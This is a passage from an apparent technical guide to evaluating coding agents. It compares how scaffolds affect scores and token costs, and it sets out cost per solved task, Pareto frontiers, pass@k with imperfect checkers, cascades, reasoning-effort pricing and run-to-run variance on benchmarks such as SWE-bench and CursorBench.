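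The test probably slightly understates what both products can do. They are designed for work with a user, and METR's tasks had none. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to commit its changes if the user wanted. METR also considered its setup of the products rough in places. It compared each product with whichever of its two scaffolds had seemed better for that model in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The results suggest that neither product adds much when the agent works alone, but they don't measure how much either one helps a developer who is working with it.

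*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found equally small average differences on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's agent software and 50.0% with deepagents, a neutral scaffold. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's software and 54.4% with deepagents. With so few tasks, Anthropic's software could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better than deepagents.

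The average for Opus also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's software was 9.0 points behind on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the data, so this result needs a new test. If the pattern holds up, an average over mixed tasks would be a poor guide for a team that does only one kind of work.

Two other sources report much larger gaps. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, normally tests models in Terminus-2, which provides only a command line. To check this setup, CAIS also ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Ramp, which sells finance software to businesses, ran a similar comparison on newer models. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) identified the models with the largest and smallest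 losses.

| Model | Tester | Vendor's scaffold | Command line only | Vendor's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | CAIS | 54.7% | 50.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | CAIS | 50.7% | 38.3% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | CAIS | 52.1% | 37.4% | 14.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Ramp | 70.4% | 60.6% | 9.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Ramp | 52.4% | 42.6% | 9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | Ramp | 64.4% | 55.4% | 9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | Ramp | 58.6% | 57.8% | 0.8 |
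| Claude Fable 5.2 | Ramp | 73.4% | 73.0% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ramp | 67.8% | 71.2% | −3.4 |

The choice of scaffold could change which model a buyer picks. In CAIS's runs, GPT-5.4 nano trails the full model by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex, so a buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 result might conclude that the small model isn't good enough. CAIS reports that the gap between the scaffolds reached 25 points for the older GPT-5. These runs used the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, which has many faulty tasks, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

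micjm's explanation is that strong models can manage without a tailored scaffold. The Claude models fit this, but the other rows don't fit as well. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same score on a general index of model ability (41 and 42), yet one lost 0.8 points with the plain command line and the other lost 9.8. Every GPT model in the table did worse outside OpenAI's scaffold, so a model's maker may matter as much as its strength. Because micjm chose the extremes, the Ramp rows also exaggerate the contrast between models.

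### Comparisons that change more than the scaffold

Some before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the scaffold's effect. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved significantly after an upgrade in February 2026, but the upgrade changed the scaffold, the containers and the token limits together. Epoch AI sensibly reran key models and shows only the new scores by default.

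The latest scaffold comparison from Artificial Analysis is closer to a controlled experiment because it holds two inexpensive models fixed, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum reasoning effort. Its coding index uses three attempts at each of 322 tasks, which reduces the influence of luck.

If the maker of GLM or a scaffold's developer has published settings for GLM-5.3-Flash, Artificial Analysis uses those and keeps them for Luna, so a scaffold could do badly with Luna because its settings were meant for GLM-5.3-Flash. Artificial Analysis also serves GLM-5.3-Flash itself for most scaffolds, while Cognition's Devin runs both models on its developer's own servers. If Devin's results differ from the rest, the hosting may be part of the reason.

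Luna also lost almost ten points at the command line in Ramp's test. A large gap between scaffolds for Luna would be useful to know about for someone who plans to run it, but it wouldn't be good evidence about Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why a scaffold can help one model and hurt another

The clearest example is OpenCode, which scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on Liu and Han's larger set. Scaffolds limit the length of a single model response, and this model sometimes exceeds the limit. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't, which probably explains the gap. A model that writes shorter responses would not have this problem. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though that increase could still be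 chance.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was the best of the three scaffolds on the 45 long tasks. It solved 27 in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two were less than two points apart. Two teams that each tested OpenCode with only one of the two models could have reached opposite conclusions about it.

Limited context is another reason. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a scaffold that trims old output can keep a long attempt going after a simpler scaffold would have run out of room. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one scaffold with a context window of 20,480 tokens. Changing the configuration raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the two configurations solved similar numbers of SWE-bench tasks. Dan and colleagues gave their models a million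 tokens of context, so trimming old output could do little to improve their results.

Models also differ in how well they use a command line. Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, kept one simple loop fixed and varied its tools, planning and context management across four models. Ready-made tools helped models that were weak at the command line, while models that were good at it did well with a command line alone, at a much lower cost. Planning improved the accuracy of weaker models, but for stronger ones it mainly saved money. Differences in command-line skill may explain why SWE-agent's editing tools helped GPT-4 Turbo so much in 2024, and why Claude Opus 5.5 does well without such tools.

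Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while scores for the models they were built from varied far less. OpenAI's models may lose points outside Codex for a similar reason, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

### Tokens vary more than scores

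The scaffold's effect on token use depends on the model. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold.

Liu and Han found the same pattern in costs. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the long tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, but a difference that small could easily be luck.

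The logs show three sources of extra tokens: the instructions and tool descriptions that the scaffold sends at every step, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The instructions and tool descriptions take about 16,600 tokens per step in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent sometimes uses the fewest tokens overall, as its short instructions would suggest, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three.

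*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, compares Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. It runs open models on hardware rented by the hour, so slower agents cost more. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32 or 33 tasks in each scaffold, but the whole set cost $22.80 in Codex and about $45 in either of the others. The cost per solved task was $0.69 in Codex and $1.41 in Claude Code. With Qwen3.8-27B, the whole set cost between $9 and $10.26 in every scaffold. imec excluded some Pi runs in which an agent looped until the four-hour limit, so Pi's real cost would be higher unless someone fixes that fault.

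Vats and Golev (2026) report a much larger figure in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

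OpenCode's reported token count is about 40 times Goose's, while their scores differ by 2 points with one model and 8 with the other. Goose's count looks too low, however. With Qwen, it averages about 750 tokens per turn, which is less than mini-SWE-agent's fixed text alone, even though Goose is a heavier scaffold and loads a list of the project's files at the start. The count probably omits most of the text that Goose resends. Vats and Golev consider the gap robust, but they also name differences in token accounting as a likely contributor.

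OpenHands and OpenCode report their tokens in the same format, so the comparison between them is more reliable. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax, for the same scores. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for a difference of less than twofold than for one of 40-fold.

Scaffolds with equal scores can also leave a user with different amounts of work. Vats and Golev classified 14 of OpenHands's 100 attempts as submitting a plausible but wrong solution, and none of the other two scaffolds' attempts. A developer would have to catch those 14 in review.

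Missing records can also distort cost comparisons. Arjmandi first calculated that Opus 4.8 cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task in deepagents as in Anthropic's software. But 58 runs had no usage records. Depending on which scaffold those runs used, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so either scaffold might be cheaper.

### An analysis in which scaffolds matter more than models

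In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tasks including programming, web research and scientific computing. The leaderboard usually runs each model both in a scaffold built for the benchmark and in one general-purpose scaffold. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

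They also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores. Predicting each score from its price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

Much of the disagreement with Dan and colleagues comes from holding price fixed. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks in each of two scaffolds, at $1 per task in the first and $10 in the second. The resolve rates are the same, but the first scaffold does far better than its price would predict, so an analysis that controls for price attributes a large effect to the scaffold. The same analysis may attribute little effect to a more expensive model even if it scores much higher, because its price already accounts for part of its lead. The result concerns value for money and doesn't show that a better scaffold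 raises scores more than a better model does.

The baselines also differ. In the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, the model must write Python for every action, including a web search. Gundlach and colleagues stress that their results are relative to this scaffold. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds built for coding. A poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can also create a large gap by itself. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

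The 100-fold figure compares the best results that each scaffold achieved at each price, so the two results behind it may come from different models. The largest differences appeared on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research results, rather than on repository repair. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, in which case a buyer wouldn't see the same saving on other work.

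Many of the leaderboard's models are also older, including DeepSeek V3, o3 and GPT-5. If weaker models depend more on ready-made tools and planning, as Wang found, scaffolds will look more important in older data. V2's high scores also left little room for improvement. Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent, for example, failed only 16 of the 642 tasks. Gundlach and colleagues allow for such ceilings by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. On their scale, Inkling's rise from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode counts as much as one from 50% to 67%.

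The two analyses do agree that the pairing of model and scaffold matters. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that need web searches and other tools, Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Pairs of models ranked in the same order in both scaffolds only about 58% of the time, barely better than chance. The top model on a leaderboard that runs every model in one scaffold may therefore be the wrong choice for a team that uses another.

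A buyer who already has a strong model and a working minimal loop has little reason, from these experiments, to expect a new scaffold to raise the resolve rate much, though it may raise or lower the bill considerably. A new scaffold is more likely to help a cheaper model, especially one that its vendor has tuned to a particular product. GPT-5.4 nano gained almost 15 points in Codex, more than many teams would get by paying for a larger model.

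## Counting cost and comparing at equal spending

An agent that costs several times as much per attempt as its baseline can be worth the money if it solves tasks that would otherwise take an engineer an afternoon, but it can be a waste if the baseline would have solved them on its second or third try. To find out which, an evaluator has to count the full cost of running each system, then work out what the cheaper one could do with the more expensive one's budget.

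### What a bill contains

A bill includes charges for input, cached text and output. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens the model processes. A system can therefore look wasteful by token count even when its dollar cost is low.

Providers charge for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the total cost should include both, along with calls to any model that checks the work.

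The cost of running an agent also includes the machine that runs its commands and tests. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, measured local computing time for five scaffolds and three inexpensive models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With Qwen3-32B, the Agentless pipeline used about 67,000 tokens per task and OpenHands used 352,000. But Agentless runs tests on many candidate patches, so it needed 728 seconds of local computing time per task, compared with 103 for OpenHands. Which is cheaper depends on what a team pays for tokens and for machines.

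Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task that covers only tokens. It applies each provider's pay-per-token prices, including any charge for writing to the cache, to the token counts the provider reports. Since November 2026 it has used each model's typical cache hit rate, measured live, instead of the rate during the test. It averages the attempts at each task, then averages across tasks, and gives its three benchmarks equal weight. It leaves attempts without usage records out of the average instead of counting them as free.

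Using a typical cache hit rate stops one unusual test from distorting the figure, but it may also hide a scaffold's poor use of the cache. The figure is a cost per attempt, so readers have to adjust it for failures themselves. For example, an agent that averages $2 per attempt and solves half its tasks costs $4 per solved task.

### Why dollar figures go out of date

CursorBench is a set of ambiguous, multi-file tasks that Cursor takes from real sessions in its code editor. Cursor has recalculated the published costs several times, after prices changed for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two sizes of GPT-5.6, and once more to include cache-write charges. Each time, the cost per task changed even though the agents had done the same work.

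Figures from different versions of a benchmark are even harder to compare. Gemini 4 Argon at low effort cost $4.09 per task in CursorBench 4.0 and $7.96 in version 4.1, although its token count fell by more than half. Cursor modified some tasks and gave agents more time in version 4.1, but those changes don't obviously explain why the cost rose while the token count fell.

A cost comparison can also become outdated when the alternatives improve, even if its figures are still accurate. In mid-2026, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported Artificial Analysis's per-task costs of $0.44 for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, in fast mode and $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. Composer looked like the obvious budget choice then, but in CursorBench 4.0, Cursor lists it at 27.7% for $0.68 per task and Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort at 42.3% for $0.32.

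Most published costs use pay-per-token prices, but many developers pay for a monthly subscription. Amplifying lists a $200 Cursor plan that includes $400 of usage at those prices. A developer who uses the whole allowance pays half the published cost per task, while one who uses only half gets no discount. Until the allowance runs out, an extra attempt costs the developer nothing, so heavy and light users could reasonably choose different agents. Providers can also change these terms. Evaluators should therefore keep token counts by type and the date of the prices, so that anyone can recalculate the bill later.

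### Failures cost more than successes

Fan and colleagues found that agents usually spend more on the tasks they fail. The most extreme case was SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 8.87 million tokens per failed attempt and 1.87 million per successful one. It solved one task in ten, so each solved task took about 82 million tokens when failed attempts are included, 44 times as many as the successful attempt alone.

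This was partly because SWE-agent could spend up to $1 per issue, and GPT-4o-mini was so cheap that it could make far more calls than the other models before reaching that limit. Agentless, whose steps are mostly fixed, used about the same number of tokens with GPT-4o-mini whether it failed (58,000) or succeeded (54,000).

Failed tasks also tend to be harder, so part of the extra spending may be reasonable effort. But models differ in how much more they spend on tasks they can't solve. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight of their models solved with 100 that none solved. GPT-5 used under half a million more tokens per task on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more.

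The cost of a single task is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every task, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

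Human estimates of difficulty predicted token use poorly. About 11% of the tasks that experts expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take under 15 minutes. The models' own forecasts of token use were also poor, and usually too low.

Dropping unusual runs can hide this variation. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran Claude Code ten times on each version of their tasks and removed the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% away from the median. That makes sense in a study of how messy code affects a typical run, but a buyer also has to pay for the unusual runs.

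### Cost per solved task and incremental cost

In an invented example, a team runs two systems, a baseline and an agent, once on each of 100 tasks. One attempt costs $0.40 with the baseline and $3.00 with the agent.

| | Agent solves | Agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline solves | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Baseline fails | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Cost per solved task is total spending, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. The baseline costs $40 to run and solves 50 tasks, or $0.80 per solved task. The agent costs $300 and solves 62, or $4.84 per solved task.

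The team also needs the incremental cost, which is the extra spending divided by the extra tasks solved, because neither figure shows the price of the agent's additional solutions. The agent costs $260 more and solves 12 more tasks, so each additional solved task costs $21.67. At $60 an hour, that is about 22 minutes of an engineer's time. If each remaining bug would take an engineer an hour, the agent is a better buy than the baseline alone, though the team should also count the time it spends reviewing patches.

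A low cost per solved task can be misleading because a system can achieve it by solving only the easy tasks. The baseline costs a sixth as much per solution as the agent, but it leaves half the tasks unsolved.

Incremental cost can be unreliable because it divides by the difference in tasks solved, which is often small and uncertain. If the agent had solved 59 tasks instead of 62, each additional task would have cost $28.89. If it had solved 65, each would have cost $17.33. Repeated runs of one system can easily vary by three tasks in a hundred, so an evaluator should report a range.

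### The Pareto frontier

When comparing more than two systems, the first step is to discard any system that another matches or beats on both price and number of tasks solved, and beats on at least one of them. The remaining systems form the Pareto frontier. As an example, the table lists, in order of cost, the top ten entries on a leaderboard from Kotlin (2026), the programming language developed by JetBrains.

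| System | Solved | Cost per task | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | Yes |
| Claude Code, Haiku 5.5 | 66.0% | $0.10 | No |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | Yes |
| Junie, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna | 69.7% | $0.35 | Yes |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.3% | $0.36 | No |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0% | $0.55 | Yes |
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | Yes |
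| OpenCode, Kimi K3 | 66.7% | $1.75 | No |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $2.64 | No |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | $3.13 | No |

The three most expensive systems are all off the frontier, because Opus 5.5 solves more tasks than any of them at a lower price. The most expensive system costs over three times as much as Opus 5.5 and solves slightly fewer tasks.

A place on the frontier doesn't make a system a good choice. Moving from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to Opus 5.5 costs 76 cents more per task and solves 7.6 more tasks per hundred, so each additional solution costs $10. A team could also split its work at random, sending about a quarter to Opus 5.5 and the rest to DeepSeek. It would then solve about 69.7% of the tasks for $0.28 each, which matches Junie's score at a lower price. The same trick beats Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On these figures, only the two ends of the frontier are worth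 buying, although gaps of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. (JetBrains also makes Junie, so it has an interest in this ranking.)

### Spending the agent's budget on the baseline

The baseline in the invented example has so far had one attempt per task, while the $3.00 spent on the agent would pay for seven. Evaluators describe the results of several attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct.

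An evaluator could run exactly k attempts and note whether any passed, but the answer would depend heavily on luck. The standard method is to run a larger number, n, and count the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If three out of ten attempts pass, 21 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 30% success rate gives 83.2%, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

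The evaluator has to make this estimate for each task separately before averaging. Averaging first can greatly overestimate the benefit of repeated tries. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

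The same uncertainty applies to the invented baseline. If it had a 50% chance on every task, seven attempts would solve about 99 of the 100. If it always solved the same 50 tasks and never the others, seven attempts would still solve 50. The single run is consistent with either extreme, so the team has to run the repeats to find out how many tasks the baseline would solve.

If the team can recognise a correct patch, it doesn't need to repeat the tasks that the baseline solved on the first attempt. After spending the first $40, the team has $260 of the agent's budget left for the 50 remaining tasks, enough for 13 more attempts at each. The baseline would match the agent if it solved 12 of the 50 in those attempts. This is quite plausible, since even if the baseline solves a task only one time in ten, it has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in 13 attempts.

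Real agents can also gain a lot from a second attempt. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 29 tasks that involve building or repairing visual games. Astra solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three, but only ten on all three attempts. An evaluator who compared one Astra attempt with a more expensive system could have credited that system with six tasks that Astra would have solved on its second attempt.

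Later attempts usually bring smaller gains. *FC-SWE* (2026) let a model retry 500 tasks, stopping at the first success on each. The model needed up to five attempts per task, and an average of 8.22 million tokens per task, to solve at least half of them. Reaching 60% took up to ten attempts and an average of 13.57 million tokens. The model therefore used about 16 million tokens per solved task for the first half, and an average of over 50 million for each additional solved task.

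### What extra attempts are worth without a perfect checker

All these calculations assume there is a way to pick out the correct patch. On a benchmark, the hidden tests do this, but a developer who receives seven patches needs another checker, such as the project's own tests, a model or a human reviewer.

Iyengar derives a formula for what happens when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct patches and 20% of its wrong ones. Each attempt has a 27% chance of producing a patch that is correct and accepted (0.3 × 0.9). It has a 41% chance of producing one that the checker accepts at all (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2). If the user submits one of the accepted patches at random, the chance that it is correct after N attempts is

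(0.27 / 0.41) × (1 − 0.59ᴺ)

The first part is the share of accepted patches that are correct, which stays at about 66% regardless of the number of attempts. The second part is the chance that the checker has accepted at least one patch, which approaches 1 as attempts increase.

| Attempts | At least one patch is correct | The submitted patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 52.3% |
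| 7 | 91.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 65.9% |

The first few attempts help nearly as much as they would with a perfect checker. After about seven attempts, the team pays for correct patches that it can't tell apart from wrong ones.

Adding more checkers may not solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. No fixed rule for dividing a budget between attempts and checks worked well in every setting, so Iyengar recommends choosing the split by running a small pilot on problems with known answers.

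Selecting among several patches can work well on repository tasks. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight patches was correct on 79.0%. Their selector used models to critique the patches and reject doubtful ones, then to compare the rest in pairs and vote. It solved 76.4% of the tasks, which is more than three-quarters of the possible gain over a single attempt.

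Solving 47 more tasks still took seven extra attempts on each of the 500 tasks, or about 74 extra attempts per additional solution. The selector's own calls add to that, since eight patches make 28 pairs to compare. Selection was much weaker with another model, Qwen3.6-27B. The selector recovered 24% of the possible gain, or 40% when it had access to more of the repository.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from choosing among different models. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each wrote one patch per task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one of the three. The picked patches solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 76.8% for Opus 4.5 alone and 84.4% if the choice had always been perfect. The 1.4-point gain over Opus 4.5 required paying for three attempts and the selection instead of one attempt.

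In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues compared published agents with simple retry strategies on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. If a model's code failed the example tests in the problem, these strategies called the model again or passed the problem to a stronger one. They matched the accuracy of much more elaborate agents at a fraction of the cost. HumanEval suited these strategies unusually well because they could check code against the example tests, whereas a GitHub issue often comes without a test.

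### Paying for the agent only when the baseline fails

A team that has a checker can combine the two systems in a cascade, where the cheap system tries every task and the expensive one tries only the tasks that the cheap one failed.

In the invented example, the baseline's first pass costs $40. A perfect automatic checker sends the baseline's 50 failures to the agent, which costs another $150 and solves 16 of them. This cascade also keeps the baseline's solutions to the four tasks that only the baseline solves.

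| Policy | Solved | Cost per task attempted | Cost per solved task | Cost per additional solved task, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 50 | $0.40 | $0.80 | |
| Agent only | 62 | $3.00 | $4.84 | $21.67 |
| Cascade, perfect checker | 66 | $1.90 | $2.88 | $9.38 |

The cascade solves more tasks than the agent alone at less than two-thirds of the price, so running the agent on everything is no longer on the frontier. With a perfect checker, a cascade is cheaper than the agent whenever the baseline's success rate is higher than its price divided by the agent's. Here the prices are $0.40 and $3.00, so the baseline only has to solve about one task in seven.

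A worse checker removes some of this advantage. Suppose it rejects one correct patch in ten and accepts one wrong patch in five, with its errors spread evenly over the tasks. It sends 45 tasks to the agent, and the cascade solves about 62 tasks at $1.75 per task attempted. That matches the agent's result for much less money, but the checker has approved ten wrong patches from the baseline, which someone will have to find later. If a person does the checking, the reviewer's time could easily cost more than the tokens saved.

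In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) tested a two-model cascade on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, tries each task first in mini-SWE-agent. If it runs out of time or its patch fails the tests, the much larger GLM-4.7 starts again from scratch. The researchers ran each model once on every task and simulated the cascade from the records, measuring cost in GPU-hours (running time multiplied by the number of graphics processors in use).

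The large model alone solved 71.2% of the tasks in 2,585 GPU-hours. The cascade solved 73.4% in 2,160 GPU-hours, 16.4% fewer. On the easiest tasks, which experts expected to take under 15 minutes, the cascade used a third fewer GPU-hours.

The savings depend on the benchmark's own tests, which the simulation uses to decide whether the small model has succeeded. A developer wouldn't have those tests. They also mean that a task counts as solved if either model solves it, so the cascade could beat the large model because it gets a second attempt that the large model alone doesn't. The extra 2.2 points are about ten tasks, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some may come from chance.

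The timeout contributed little to the saving. The saving was largest when the small model could run for 120 minutes, which was already the limit for every run, so the decision to pass on a task depended mostly on the test results. Shorter limits saved less because they interrupted the small model on tasks it would have solved.

The cascade also took longer, averaging 84.5 minutes per task instead of 41.6, because many tasks went through both models in turn. This may be acceptable for overnight work, but it would be a poor choice for a developer waiting for the result.

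### More reasoning effort is another purchase

Raising a model's reasoning effort costs money, just as moving to a bigger model does. CursorBench 4.1 gives scores and prices for 12 models at several settings. The incremental cost in the table is calculated as if the benchmark's correctness score were the share of tasks solved.

| Effort | Fable 5.2: score | Cost per task | Cost per additional solved task | Haiku 5.5: score | Cost per task | Cost per additional solved task |
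|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.4% | $4.26 | | 27.8% | $0.08 | |
| Medium | 54.2% | $5.01 | $94 | 34.2% | $0.17 | $1.41 |
| High | 56.5% | $10.51 | $239 | 37.5% | $0.31 | $4.24 |
| Extra high | 58.8% | $17.84 | $319 | 45.2% | $0.56 | $3.25 |
| Max | 61.3% | $48.11 | $1,211 | 48.4% | $1.14 | $18.13 |

Fable's last step up to maximum effort costs $1,211 for each additional solved task, or about 20 hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. You couldn't tell this from the average cost at maximum effort, which is $78 per solved task. Even the last step is cheap for Haiku.

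Switching models can be better value than raising the effort. Gemini 4 Neon at medium effort scores 57.7% for $3.07, which beats Fable at low, medium and high effort on both score and price. Neon at extra high effort scores 65.4% for $10.67, so none of Fable's five settings is on this benchmark's cost-score frontier.

Lower effort doesn't always save money either. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $8.64 per task at low effort but $7.22 at medium effort, and it scores 5.4 points higher at medium. By Cursor's count, it used less than half as many tokens at low effort, but it took 127 steps rather than 83, and each step may have added a charge for rereading the conversation.

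Cursor has a commercial interest in these figures. It ranked its own model in version 4.0, though not in 4.1, and it bases a customer savings calculator on the benchmark's costs. Epoch AI describes CursorBench as an internal suite, so outsiders cannot check much of the grading. Composer 2.5's poor result suggests that Cursor hasn't simply tuned the benchmark to favour its own model. Cursor also warns that small differences may not be meaningful, which applies to several steps in the table.

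In the academic study *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, from coding to customer service, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. Higher effort lowered accuracy in more than half of their comparisons. On CursorBench 4.1, by contrast, every increase in effort raised the score for all 12 models.

The age of the models may explain much of the difference. Kapoor and colleagues varied the effort of only three models, all from 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. For the two Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. Many of the tasks did not involve code. The finding is weak evidence that extra effort harms current coding agents, but it is a good reason to test higher effort before paying for it.

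That test should include repeated attempts at a lower setting. One attempt by Fable 5.2 at maximum effort costs as much as 11 at low effort. With a reliable checker, the 11 low-effort attempts would match the maximum-effort attempt if together they solved only eight more tasks per hundred than a single low-effort attempt does.

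## Testing for tasks that only the agent solves

In the invented example, the agent solved 16 tasks that the baseline failed. Each system attempted each task only once, so this result doesn't show that the baseline can't solve them. The baseline might solve several of the 16 on its next attempt, and the agent might fail some of them.

### One failure can be bad luck

Suppose the baseline always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the other 40. One run then leaves about 50 failures: the 40 tasks it never solves and about 10 that it solves half the time. Rerunning the baseline on those 50 tasks will solve about 5 of them. A product identical to the baseline would therefore seem to solve 10% of the tasks that the baseline "can't solve".

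The effect can be larger in practice. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports two runs of Qwen3.7 Max in mini-SWE-agent, with identical settings, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scores were close, at 70.6% and 72.8%, but 53 tasks passed in only one of the two runs. The second run solved 32 (22%) of the 147 tasks that the first run failed.

Very small differences can lead two attempts at the same task to different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two attempts by Qwen3-32B to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then it planned to search for the class in one attempt and to check the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory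 and solved the task. Both attempts ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of tokens, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the output.

Weaker systems often have many tasks that they solve in some runs but not others. *Contain, Conform, Compare*, a 2026 study of small coding agents, includes eight baseline runs on each of 128 tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that the baseline never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10, and sometimes solved the other 35, with an average success rate of about 43% on those 35. In one experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so over a third of the tasks had mixed results.

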